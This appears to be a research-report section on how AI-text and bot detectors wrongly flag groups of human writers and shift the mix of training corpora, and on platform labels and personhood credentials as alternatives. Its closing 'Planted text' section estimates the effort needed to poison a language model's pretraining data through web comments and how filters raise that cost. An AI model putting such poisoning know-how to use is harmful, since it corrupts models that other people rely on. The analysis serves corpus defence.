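Detectors can also wrongly flag human writing in languages they weren't trained on. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested five free detectors trained on English on 1,530 Kazakh passages published before ChatGPT. The false positive rates were 81.4% for TMR, 59.3% for Desklib, 25.5% for Fakespot, 11.8% for OpenAI's detector and 0% for HC3. HC3 didn't flag the machine-written passages either, so its 0% rate doesn't make it better than the others.

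Some detectors wrongly flagged student reports and essays more often, and Desklib flagged 79.6% of them. When Ozaman cut passages to their first 50 words, the share flagged by Fakespot rose to 87.6%, while the share flagged by TMR fell to 14.2%. With thresholds adjusted so that each tool flagged only 1% of a separate set of human passages, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text.

In a final check of 52 passages, Ozaman judged only 33 valid. Most of the others were broken, cut off or apparently machine-translated. But TMR also flagged 28 of the 33 valid passages, so poor data doesn't explain its errors.

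Training on Kazakh helped a great deal. Ozaman's own detector flagged 0.9% of the human passages and caught 85.2% of the text from language models whose output it had trained on, though Ozaman chose the detector's settings after seeing test results. Smaller languages therefore need not have high error rates, but somebody has to collect human writing in each language first. Ozaman also cites a study by Al Ali and colleagues (2026) that looked for the English learners' problem in Czech and found no systematic bias.

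### Why the errors differ by group

Most of these results are consistent with detectors learning what is typical of the humans in their training data. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained AI-text detectors, like zero-shot ones, mostly measure how typical a text is. Predictable human writing therefore scores as machine-like, and unusual human writing can too if the training data contains too little of it.

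The second effect follows from simple arithmetic. Let w be a group's share of the human training examples. Then, for any habit of style:

share of human examples with the habit = w × share within the group + (1 − w) × share among everyone else

Suppose the habit appears in 40% of the group's texts, 2% of other people's and 8% of machine texts. If the group supplies 1% of the human examples, the habit appears in 2.4% of them. It is then more than three times as common in machine text, so a detector will count it as evidence of a machine. If the group supplies 25%, the habit appears in 11.5% of the human examples and becomes evidence of a human, even though the group's writing hasn't changed.

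This fits Botometer's errors on people who use several languages and the effect of training on Kazakh. It also fits the influence-campaign classifier's errors. That classifier had the added problem that the people it wrongly flagged shared a first language with the accounts it was meant to catch.

Text length can cause false flags in the same way. In Ozaman's training data, the machine texts were shorter than the human ones. One detector trained on this data flagged 7.6% of full human passages but 24.4% of 50-word excerpts.

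Kirichenko suggests that some apparent group differences come from the conditions in which people write. English learners often follow a taught formula in exam essays, and strict rules can make any text look more machine-like. This could explain part of the gap Liang found, but probably less of the gap in BAID, where both groups wrote essays for the same kind of assessment.

Predictability explains other results less well. The posts from the autism communities were no more predictable than the others, and their sentence lengths varied just as much, so predictability can't explain why the detector flagged more of them. Some other feature of style or subject might. In Park's results, the same edits moved scores in opposite directions. This could be because each detector learned a different standard of typical writing, but an explanation that allows for both predictable and unusual text can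 account for almost any result after the fact. It can't be used to predict which groups a new detector will flag, so a corpus builder has to measure that directly.

### Groups without measurements

None of these studies gives an account-level false positive rate for people who post in several languages, cross-post from other services, or have a disability. None tests Chinese or Iranian users with a classifier trained on their own governments' campaigns, or covers people who dictate their posts or use predictive text because typing is difficult. BAID covers only English and groups all students with disabilities together, so it gives no rate for dyslexic writers. Wyss and Overdorf's datasets overlapped too little for them to study combinations such as older non-native speakers.

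A very low overall error rate would limit the harm even to groups that nobody has measured. For example, Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 old web pages, so any group that wrote at least 1% of those pages had an observed false positive rate of no more than about 1%. This result is weak evidence about smaller groups, short posts or recent writing. When a free detector has an error rate of 15% or more, the average can hide much larger differences between groups. Measuring those differences requires writing by people who have disclosed their language, age or disability, which most web pages don't record.

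## How would detection errors change whose writing a model learns from?

If a filter wrongly removes some groups' writing more often than others', the mix of human writing in the corpus changes. The new mix depends on each group's share of the text and its false positive rate:

new share of human text = old share × (1 − false positive rate) ÷ (the same product added up over all groups)

Suppose a group wrote 100 of 1,000 human-written pages. A filter wrongly removes 20% of the group's pages and 2% of everyone else's, which leaves 80 pages by the group and 882 by everyone else. The group's share falls from 10% to 8.3%. If the filter instead removes 60% of the group's pages, 40 remain and the share falls to 4.3%.

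If English learners wrote 10% of a corpus, filtering would reduce their share only to 9.1% at the error rates Basu and colleagues measured (23% for English learners and 15% for other students). At the rates from Liang's older test (61% and 5%), their share would fall to 4.3%.

Each group's share of the training data depends on the proportion of its text that survives filtering, so the same gap between error rates changes the shares more when the filter is strict. If a filter removes 2% of one group's text and 7% of another's, the second group's text shrinks by about 5% relative to the first's. If it removes 90% and 95%, the second group's text shrinks by half relative to the first's.

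### Accounts lost and text lost

The formula needs the share of a group's text that the filter removes, but account-level detectors have false positive rates for accounts. The two differ if wrongly flagged people write more or less than others. Let f be the share of a group's members whom the detector wrongly flags, and let k be how much they write on average, compared with members it doesn't flag. Then

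share of the group's text lost = f × k ÷ (f × k + 1 − f)

A filter that wrongly flags 20% of a minority group and 2% of the majority would cut the minority's share of the text from 10% to 8.3% if flagged people write as much as others in their group. If they write three times as much, the minority loses 43% of its text and the majority loses 6%, so the minority's share falls to 6.3%. If they write only a third as much, it falls to 9.4%. Botometer could produce either of the last two results, because it has wrongly flagged both unusually active people and people who had hardly posted.

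For *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) collected 9.2 million tweets about AI tools and used Botometer to remove likely bots. It flagged 38,349 accounts, roughly 1.6% of the users, but those accounts had written 20% of the tweets. That is about 48 tweets each, compared with three for the average user in the final dataset. Part of this gap exists because the researchers screened only users with more than ten tweets. Nobody knows how many of the flagged accounts belonged to people.

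Some researchers remove the most active users instead of using a bot detector. Before training language models on tweets, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, dropped every tweet by the 1% of users who had posted most, because they assumed that bots are among the most active users. This rule removes 1% of accounts, whether or not they are bots, and always removes more than 1% of the text. In *Tweet Insights* (2023), the same rule and the removal of near-duplicates reduced a collection of 220 million tweets to 154 million.

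### Bots that imitate a group

A filter also misses some bots, and their text stays in the corpus. If those bots write like members of a particular group, much of what a model learns about how that group writes may come from bots.

Suppose a corpus has 100 pages by real members of a group and 20 by bots imitating them, so imitations make up 17% of what looks like the group's writing. If a filter catches half of the imitations and wrongly removes 20% of the real pages, 10 imitations and 80 real pages remain, and the imitations' share falls to 11%. If it instead wrongly removes 60% of the real pages, only 40 of them remain, and the imitations' share rises to 20%. The share rises whenever the filter's false positive rate for the group is higher than its recall on the imitations. Counting pages in the group's dialect would underestimate the loss, because the count would include the imitations.

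In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) found signs of such imitation in the web corpus C4. They studied African American Language (AAL), the variety of English that many African Americans speak. Three native speakers with training in linguistics judged 1,054 texts that a dialect classifier had selected. They judged 51% of the texts with recognisable AAL features in the standard version of C4 unlikely to be by a native speaker. Of these, 70% did not seem to be written by a person. The rest included advertising by corporate social media accounts and forum posts that exaggerated the dialect.

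C4 dates from 2020 at the latest, so chatbots can't be the cause. The figures don't describe all AAL in the corpus, because the researchers favoured texts with high classifier scores. The judges may also have been too suspicious, since annotators in an earlier study judged 21% of human-written AAL texts to be unnatural or probably not human. Even so, a filter that wrongly removed an AAL speaker's posts from such a corpus would be removing real AAL from a sample that already contains many poor imitations.

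### Has anyone measured the change?

No published study appears to have filtered a pretraining corpus by author, measured each group's share before and after, and trained a model on both versions. StarCoder and BlenderBot were trained on bot-filtered text, but the filter descriptions don't specify whose writing was removed. Loureiro and colleagues tested their models on seven classification tasks and on tweets from different periods. These tests can't show whether the activity rule affected some groups more than others.

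Murayama and colleagues report how many tweets survived filtering in each language, though they did not train a language model on them. The filtering kept 91% of the Dutch tweets and 88% of the Turkish ones, but only 66% of the Chinese and 62% of the Korean. The dataset had about one and a half times as many Korean tweets as Dutch ones before filtering, and almost equal numbers afterwards. The bot filter removed most of the discarded tweets, though two other rules also contributed. Korean may have lost more tweets because it had more bots, because Botometer wrongly flagged more Korean speakers, or both. Botometer's poor results on German accounts make the second explanation plausible, but distinguishing between the two would require a labelled sample in each language.

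### How existing filters change the mix

Research shows that filters for quality, language and toxicity can remove text unevenly, although a bot detector may make different errors.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, come closest to studying authors. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with a page describing their creator. From these descriptions, they worked out whether the creator was a person or an organisation, and often the person's occupation and the country. They then ran six quality filters and four English-language filters on another page from each site.

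Pages by individuals generally did better than pages by organisations. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organisations can pay for professional writing and editing. One common set of quality rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and many were product lists. The researchers found no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores.

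The researchers did find large regional differences. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as an English page from Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages contained two languages, and in others the filter had mistaken local names for foreign text. Topic explained part of the gap, but after the researchers adjusted for it, pages from Asia still scored lowest on all four language filters.

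A filter's effect on the mix of writers depends heavily on how strict it is. The quality rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. If Eastern Asia supplied 10% of a corpus and Northern Europe the rest, these rules would reduce Eastern Asia's share to 9.4%. The effect was much larger when the researchers kept only the 10% of pages scored highest by a classifier trained to prefer pages that Reddit users had linked to. This kept 43% of the pages by game developers, which would more than quadruple their share of the corpus.

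In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) measured who is mentioned in the text rather than who wrote it. They identified about 128,000 mentions of real people in each of five Common Crawl samples and tested seven filters on the surrounding passages. The table combines the study's removal rates for people of Western and post-colonial origin, then applies the composition formula to calculate women's share of the mentions after filtering.

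| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| List of banned words used for C4 | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.4% | 12.4% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.3% | 33.2% | 24.7% |

The toxicity classifier removed mentions of women almost three times as often as mentions of men, but it removed so little that women's share of mentions barely changed. The quality filters had a larger effect, increasing women's share. A high ratio of error rates can therefore have a tiny effect on the corpus, while a filter designed without gender in mind can have a larger one.

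The C4 word list had a much greater effect on dialect. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 documents classified as African American Language (AAL) in a version of C4 made without the list and 280,604 in the standard version. The list removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents, which reduced their share of the corpus from 0.11% to 0.08%. They also tested 16 more recent filters that check language, toxicity or quality, and 13 were more likely to remove AAL than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions were trained using Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little AAL.

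These results depend on a dialect classifier that makes many mistakes. The judges found features of AAL in 45% of the C4 texts that the classifier gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAL, but in only 23% of those it gave 90% or more. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names. The test of the 16 filters used texts with a probability of at least 80%, so some filters may have been removing junk rather than AAL. The filters may still be biased against AAL, but the test can't measure by how much.

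*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audits how filters treat mentions of gender identity and region. It examines 72,659 Common Crawl sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 word list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people. It had flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the transgender mentions (3.5%) than of the cisgender ones (5.7%) because it contained no slurs against transgender people.

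These percentages can't go into the composition formula, because they leave out every sentence that no filter flagged. They also concern the people mentioned, who may not be the authors. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. That suggests a high rate of false positives, but the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

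### What a smaller share does to a model

The best evidence that such losses affect a model comes from Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They scored C4 documents for toxicity and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the documents that scored below each of three thresholds, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of them. With the strictest filter, the chance that at least one of 25 unprompted outputs was toxic fell from 16% to 4%.

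But the filtered models became worse at predicting ordinary text. The decline was greatest for text about marginalised groups or in their dialects, including African American English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, a paper from the same year, reports a similar pattern for methods that make a model less toxic without filtering its pretraining corpus. These models were worse at predicting African American English and at continuing prompts written in it.

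Welbl and colleagues changed the training data, so their result is good evidence that filtering can make a model worse at a group's language. It doesn't show how much of the harm came from the group's smaller share of the data, because the filter also changed which of the group's texts remained. An author filter would probably remove far less than 78% of a corpus, so its effect could be much smaller.

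The evidence on opinions is weaker. Ceron and colleagues did not change the training data, and the experiment on Chinese state media only added text from one source. Stranisci and colleagues cite Feng, Park and others (2023) to argue that removing political viewpoints from pretraining data would give a model's output a political slant. None of this work tests what happens to a model's opinions when a filter wrongly removes a tenth or a half of one community.

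The two kinds of harm may also depend on different quantities. A model needs enough examples to learn a dialect, so a large group could lose a fifth of its text with little effect, but a small group could not. How common an opinion seems depends on its share of the text, so uneven filtering could make even a large group's views look rarer. This is a reasonable guess from the evidence on facts and popularity, but nobody has tested it with an author filter.

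### When leaving the bots in is worse

Leaving bot-written text in a corpus may also distort whose writing a model learns from. An extreme case is the Egyptian Arabic edition of Wikipedia, where one registered user automatically created more than a million articles from English ones, using fixed templates and Google Translate. These articles make up 63% of the edition's content pages, according to Alshahrani, Wali and Matthews in *Learning From Arabic Corpora*. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) argues that such articles misrepresent native speakers' culture and opinions. Removing this user's articles would bring the edition much closer to what Egyptians wrote.

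Wikipedia's own labels would not help, because the account isn't registered as a bot. Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2023) report in *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing* that only 15 of the edition's 1.6 million articles are labeled as bot-generated.

The same paper contains the closest thing to a training experiment with an author filter. Alshahrani and colleagues checked the creator of each article in the Standard Arabic and Moroccan Arabic editions against Wikipedia's lists of bots. Bots had created 40% of the Standard Arabic articles and 12% of the Moroccan ones. They trained models on each edition with and without the bot-created articles, then tested whether the models had learned facts about 20 Arab states, such as their capitals and currencies. According to *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation*,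 models trained on bot-generated or template-translated articles did worse than those trained on human-written ones.

Some of that difference may come from the amount of text. The Egyptian edition has more articles than the Standard Arabic one but only a quarter as many words. The test also can't show whether removing bots made the models more representative of Arabic speakers, because a capital city is the same whoever writes about it.

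Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, show that removing bot text can help or harm models for small languages. They removed duplicates, near-duplicates and text in the wrong script from every Wikipedia except English. They didn't use author information, but the more bot-written articles an edition had, the more near-duplicates they tended to remove (a correlation of 0.63). They then trained a small model on the original text and on the filtered text in each of 50 languages and tested how well it classified text by topic.

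For most languages, filtering made little difference. In Cebuano, a language of the Philippines whose Wikipedia is 99% bot-written, it improved performance by 12%, even though it removed 80% of the six million articles. In Acehnese, an Indonesian language, it removed 54% of only 13,000 articles, and the score fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Apparently, the model had so little text to learn from that even bot-like articles helped. A model that had already trained on many other languages scored 0.08 higher with the filtered Acehnese text than with the unfiltered text. Removing the same number of articles at random generally gave worse results than filtering.

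Bots that don't imitate a particular group reduce its share of the whole corpus. A filter raises that share again only if it removes a smaller proportion of the group's text than of the corpus as a whole. The table shows the effect on a group that wrote 10% of the human text when the filter catches 90% of the bots' text and wrongly removes 2% of the majority's.

| Bots' share of all text | Group's share with no filter | With a filter that removes 20% of the group's text | With a filter that removes 60% of it |
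|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 3.0% |

With a 20% false positive rate, the filter brings the group's share closer to its true 10% only if bots write more than about 19% of the text. With a 60% rate, bots would have to write more than about 64%. If the detector caught only half of the bots' text, the 19% threshold at the 20% false positive rate would rise to 35%.

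These percentages are shares of text, so a few very active bots can justify a filter. They also apply separately to each language, site or topic. The Cebuano Wikipedia is far above the level of bot text at which filtering starts to help, while a forum with few bots may be well below it. A single filter for the whole web could help the first group of writers and harm the second. The calculation changes if the bots pose as members of the group, because leaving them in then makes the group look larger by adding text that none of its members wrote.

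## Could platform labels or proof of personhood replace detection?

A corpus builder who doesn't trust the detectors could turn to platforms, which have better evidence. In 2021, a fault on Reddit let a volunteer moderator see the site's internal notes on comments it had removed as spam. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) reports that the notes listed the account's age, email provider, internet provider, browser, language settings and a fingerprint of its encrypted connection. Hardly any of this appears in a public archive of comments, and outsiders see only some of the conclusions that platforms draw from it.

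### Reddit's labels and checks

Reddit announced a new bot policy on 25 March 2026. Accounts that use automation in permitted ways get an "App" label, and suspicious accounts may have to show that a person runs them (PPC Land, 2026). Reddit is also making it easier for users to report suspected bots, and it continues to remove about 100,000 accounts a day.

The App label is the most useful of these to a corpus builder. It comes from a register of known bots, so it doesn't flag people just because their names contain "bot", as Talbot does. But it covers only bots that developers register or Reddit identifies, and someone running a bot that poses as a voter won't register it. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that since 31 March the labels have appeared on account profiles instead of on the content itself, so a builder may have to look up every author.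 The label can also cover human writing, because a moderator who runs a script from a personal account might get one despite typing every comment. This is partly why Reddit encourages separate accounts for automation.

Reddit's human verification checks cover very few accounts. TechSpot lists unusually rapid posting and technical anomalies as triggers. For now, Reddit relies on methods such as Face ID and passkeys, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. A passkey is a login stored on a phone or security key that requires a physical action, such as a touch. Using one suggests that somebody was present, but one person could approve a hundred accounts this way. Reddit is also considering iris scans through World ID, and government identity documents where the law requires them.

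Passing a proof-of-personhood check shows that a person is behind the account, but not that the person wrote the text. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, calls writing with AI "part of how people will communicate", and the company lets individual communities set their own rules on it. A paid troll would also pass this kind of check easily.

Reddit described further measures in July 2026, covered in Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Chatbots cite Reddit often, which gives marketers a reason to plant recommendations there. Reddit now screens new accounts early and uses language models to look for coordinated behaviour. It blocks about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Global Dating Insights' *Reddit Reports Over 23 Million Daily Spam Views* (2026), and cancels nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land.

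Fake votes matter because some corpus filters use votes as a sign of quality. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found upvotes on sale for two cents each. The first version of Dolma kept Reddit comments with at least three more upvotes than downvotes. At two cents a vote, an advertiser could have met that rule for about six cents if Reddit hadn't caught the fake votes.

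Reddit's removals make any later copy of the site cleaner without any work by the corpus builder. But a missing post is a poor sign that its author was a bot. Reddit reported that moderators, staff and the authors themselves removed 154 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025. Only 54% of staff removals were for spam.

Reddit does not appear to have published how many of its account removals were mistakes or how many appeals succeeded. If 1% of the 100,000 accounts it removes each day belonged to people, it would wrongly remove 365,000 accounts a year. Users worried about wrongful removals when Reddit announced the policy. One said Instagram had mistaken her for a bot and had not restored her account after she sent videos of herself. Other users might report people as bots to silence unpopular views.

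### X's country labels

In November 2025, X, formerly Twitter, introduced labels that bear more directly on deception. A panel on each public profile now shows where the account is based, when it joined and how often it has changed its username. According to Social Media Today, X infers the location from the internet addresses an account has used. Users can show a region instead of a country, but can't turn the label off. Government accounts are exempt.

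The labels quickly exposed some apparent impostors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *A new X update is pulling back the curtain on MAGA influencers*, describes an "America First" account with more than 400,000 followers that X placed in eastern Europe. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, in *'Based in Russia'*, found a German-language account that often highlighted crimes by migrants and claimed to be in the EU, but X placed it in western Asia. Most of the mismatched accounts they found had a paid subscription that can let users earn money from posts, so the motive may have been profit. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported no evidence that foreign states ran the exposed accounts.

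Some of X's country labels were wrong. X placed the American author Hank Green in Japan and the news organisation Euronews first in the United States and then in France. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, admitted that the data were "not 100%", particularly for some older accounts. X removed some of the information about where people had created their accounts. Bier soon claimed that the tool was nearly 99.9% accurate, but X has not published its method, so outsiders can't check his figure.

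Even if X labels the country of 99.9% of accounts correctly, many mismatches between the label and the country an account claims would be errors. Suppose 5,000 of a million accounts claim a false country. About 1,000 honest accounts would also get a wrong label, so about one mismatch in six would be a mistake. At 99% accuracy, about two in three would be mistakes.

A filter that dropped accounts whose location labels didn't match their apparent location would also remove some people who have legitimate reasons for the mismatch. Many Russians use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country, because Russia blocks many social media platforms. Several Russian war bloggers who appear to post from Russia have labels that place them in Ireland. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) objects that the labels endanger journalists,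 activists and people who have fled their countries, and that users never gave meaningful consent. A careful propagandist could still get past the filter by using a VPN to appear American.

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential would let people prove to any website that they are human without giving their name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, after a check with an offline component, such as an appointment or a physical document. Nobody must be able to use the credential to trace its holder from site to site, even if the issuer and the sites share their records.

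One way to separate the identity check from later use is a blind signature. In a design for the European Union by Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, an issuer checks a person's official digital identity and then signs a random number, called a token, without seeing it. The browser first disguises the token, and removes the disguise after the issuer has signed it. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a public number n. If m is the token, r the disguise, e a public exponent and d the issuer's secret exponent, then

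browser sends m × rᵉ → issuer returns (m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r → browser divides by r and keeps mᵈ

In a toy version, n is 33, e is 3 and d is 7. To disguise the token 5 with r = 2, the browser computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. The browser divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. Any site can verify the signature by checking that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, the original token. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise 5 or 14 later. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

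A token proves that the issuer checked somebody, but someone with ten tokens could pose as ten people. Porcelli's issuer therefore limits how many tokens it signs for each holder in a given period. A stricter method computes a pseudonym from the holder's credential and the site's name. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one site, so the site can easily spot a second account. The person's pseudonyms on other sites are unrelated to it. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing anything else.

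Proof of personhood addresses a corpus builder's best reason to filter by author. An office of 30 trolls could run 30 verified accounts on a forum but not a thousand, no matter who or what wrote the posts. The protection is weaker across the whole web, because the same 30 people could join 50 forums and look like 1,500 authors. The privacy rule would prevent anyone from using the credentials to discover the overlap.

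A credential also does not show who wrote the text. Adler and colleagues accept that a holder might hand a verified account to an AI system. Porcelli's design deliberately allows programs to act for a person. It also includes a website badge, which proves that a person vouched for the site but not that they wrote its pages.

### Rented identities and missing documents

Idena, a blockchain project that tried to give each person one account, shows how credentials can fail even when software can't obtain them. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve picture puzzles in the same two minutes. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that bots failed to create fake accounts this way. But participants earned between $2 and $14 for each round, and organisers began paying people to take the test and hand over control of their accounts.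 By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts.

Adler and colleagues suggest regular re-authentication to discourage transfers. Idena already required it, and the organisers paid people to come back. Idena's rewards made the problem worse, but a political campaign could pay people with its own money. In 2023 ForkLog reported that iris scans for World ID, then called Worldcoin, cost $30 in China. A thousand identities would cost $30,000 at that price, which might deter a small spammer but not a government.

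Sharing can also happen without payment. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) distinguishes systems that check a device from those that check the person using it. Once a site remembers a device as verified, anyone who borrows the device can pass. Checking the person repeatedly reduces this risk but makes the system more annoying to use.

Many people could not get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could deny one to dissidents. Porcelli's design excludes people without a suitable device and residents of countries outside the EU. A state that runs the issuer or gets its records can also learn who holds proofs, though not what they read.

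These gaps would change the mix of authors more than most detector errors do. Suppose a group wrote 10% of a corpus, and 20% of its members have credentials, compared with 60% of everyone else. If members of both groups write equally often, keeping only text by verified authors would reduce the group's share to 3.6%.

Existing proof-of-personhood systems are far from covering everyone who could take part. Biometric Update reports that 18 million people have scanned their irises for World ID. If all of them used Reddit every day, they would make up about 15% of its daily users. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* lists nine countries and territories that have investigated or banned the system, including Brazil, Kenya and Spain. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that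 World ID's developer now plans to shrink its presence in most markets and focus on business customers.

EU law requires member states to offer a free digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026, which could reach many more people. But a wallet can currently give one user several pseudonyms with the same issuer, so Porcelli's limit would apply to each pseudonym rather than each person. Browser developers are working on another system, PACT, which relies on things such as a phone number or a subscription. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than they cost an ordinary user.

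No credential can authenticate the text already in web archives, because verifying an account holder today doesn't show who ran the account in 2019.

### Using only old text

A date cutoff is much simpler. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so a corpus that stops just before then avoids most text by language models. Later web text contains much more of it. Porcelli cites an estimate that about 35% of new websites in mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

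A cutoff is also hard to cheat if the builder uses the crawl date. A website can put a false date on an article, but a page that a crawler saved in October 2022 can't contain anything written later. Nobody has to judge the author or collect personal data.

Older bots and trolls remain, however. Adler and colleagues cite nearly 18 million bot-generated comments in a 2017 US government consultation on internet regulation. A builder worried about distorted opinion would still have to deal with these comments, as well as the troll accounts and dialect imitations from the same period.

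The cutoff also discards everything people have written since, which by December 2026 is four years of news, science and slang. It leaves out people who were too young to post in 2022 and communities that came online later. Languages that had little text on the web before the cutoff may lose the most. A builder could reduce this loss by taking most of the corpus from old crawls and applying stricter checks to a smaller amount of recent text.

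### Comparing the options

| Option | Text it covers | Main errors | Privacy | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's App label | Accounts that Reddit knows are automated | Misses disguised bots; may include people who use scripts | Little risk | People who automate from a personal account |
| Reddit's human checks | A few suspicious accounts | Trolls and AI-written text pass | Depends on the method, from passkeys to identity documents | People wrongly suspected who can't or won't verify |
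| X's country labels | Most X accounts | VPNs, travel and faulty location data | Serious risk for people in danger | Exiles, migrants and VPN users |
| Personhood credentials | Posts made after the author verifies | Rented credentials; AI-written text from verified people | Strong by design, though an issuer may know who enrolled | People without documents or devices, or who distrust the issuer |
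| Cutoff in late 2022 | All text in older crawls | Keeps earlier bots and trolls | No new data needed | Everyone who has written since, especially new writers |

Labels and credentials may be more useful for testing a detector than for replacing one. If a few thousand verified people agreed to share their posts, a corpus builder could measure how often a detector wrongly flags them, without removing anyone who lacks a credential. This sample would miss refugees, people without documents and others who can't get verified, so the builder would need to recruit them separately.

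## How accurate would a filter have to be?

The accuracy a filter needs depends on how much harm an inauthentic text does and how much a genuine one is worth. Suppose a text has probability p of having an inauthentic author. Let H be the harm of keeping it if the author is inauthentic, and V the value lost by removing it if the author is genuine. A corpus builder should remove the text when

p × H > (1 − p) × V

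If k is V divided by H, this means removing the text when p is above k ÷ (k + 1). Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, derive the same cutoff for decisions such as loans and bail. The cutoff is 50% if losing a human text is as bad as keeping an inauthentic one, and 90% if it is nine times as bad.

A filter as a whole does more good than harm if its precision is above this cutoff. A formula from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper on tools that predict reoffending, converts that into a limit on false positives:

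false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

The table gives the highest false positive rate at which a filter with 90% recall breaks even.

| Base rate | If losing a human text costs as much as keeping a bot text | If it costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 15% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |

The 2017 version of Botometer had a false positive rate of 15% and recall of 89%. If removing a human's text did as much harm as keeping a bot's, this version would barely pass at a base rate of 15% and would fail badly at 5%.

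The harm from filtering errors also varies within a corpus and depends on the filter's purpose. English web text is so plentiful that losing one page hardly matters, but in Acehnese even bot-like articles seemed to help a model.

### Planted text

The rule above treats each text separately, which doesn't suit poisoning. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded, so the harm of one more document depends on how many others got in. A more useful measure is how many pages an attacker has to try:

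attempts = documents needed ÷ (chance of inclusion × (1 − recall))

The table uses 250 documents and the 0.13% chance of inclusion that Graf and colleagues estimated. Only 3.4% of the pages they scanned had comments, so an attacker who posts only on those pages needs far fewer posts.

| Filter's recall | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 192,000 | 6,500 |
| 50% | 385,000 | 13,000 |
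| 90% | 1.9 million | 65,000 |
| 99% | 19 million | 650,000 |

A filter with 90% recall forces the attacker to post ten times as many comments but doesn't prevent the attack, because software can post 65,000 comments. The attacker wouldn't run out of pages either. If 3.4% of Olmo 3's raw documents carry comments, there are more than 8 billion such documents, although many are copies. Someone who tried 10 million pages would get about 13,000 documents into an unfiltered corpus. The filter would need recall above 99.2% to keep that number below 100.

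Recall may also be lower against a careful attacker than on a benchmark. Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker can run publicly released filtering tools on a comment before posting it. Many commenters also have no account to check. WordPress, publishing software that allows anonymous comments by default, ran on 85% of the pages with comments.

Removing most of the planted text may also barely change what a model learns. A filter with 90% recall would cut planted text from 0.1% to 0.01% of the training tokens. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, that reduction lowered the shift in preferences before instruction tuning only from 19.0 to 18.7 points.

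### A general surplus of bot text

Ordinary bot text probably does harm roughly in proportion to its share of the corpus, so partial removal helps more. If bots wrote 20% of a corpus, a filter with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate would reduce their share to 2.5%, which may be enough to limit model collapse, provided the human text remains. On a topic where bots wrote 80% of the text, the same filter would leave their share at 29%, which may be too high.

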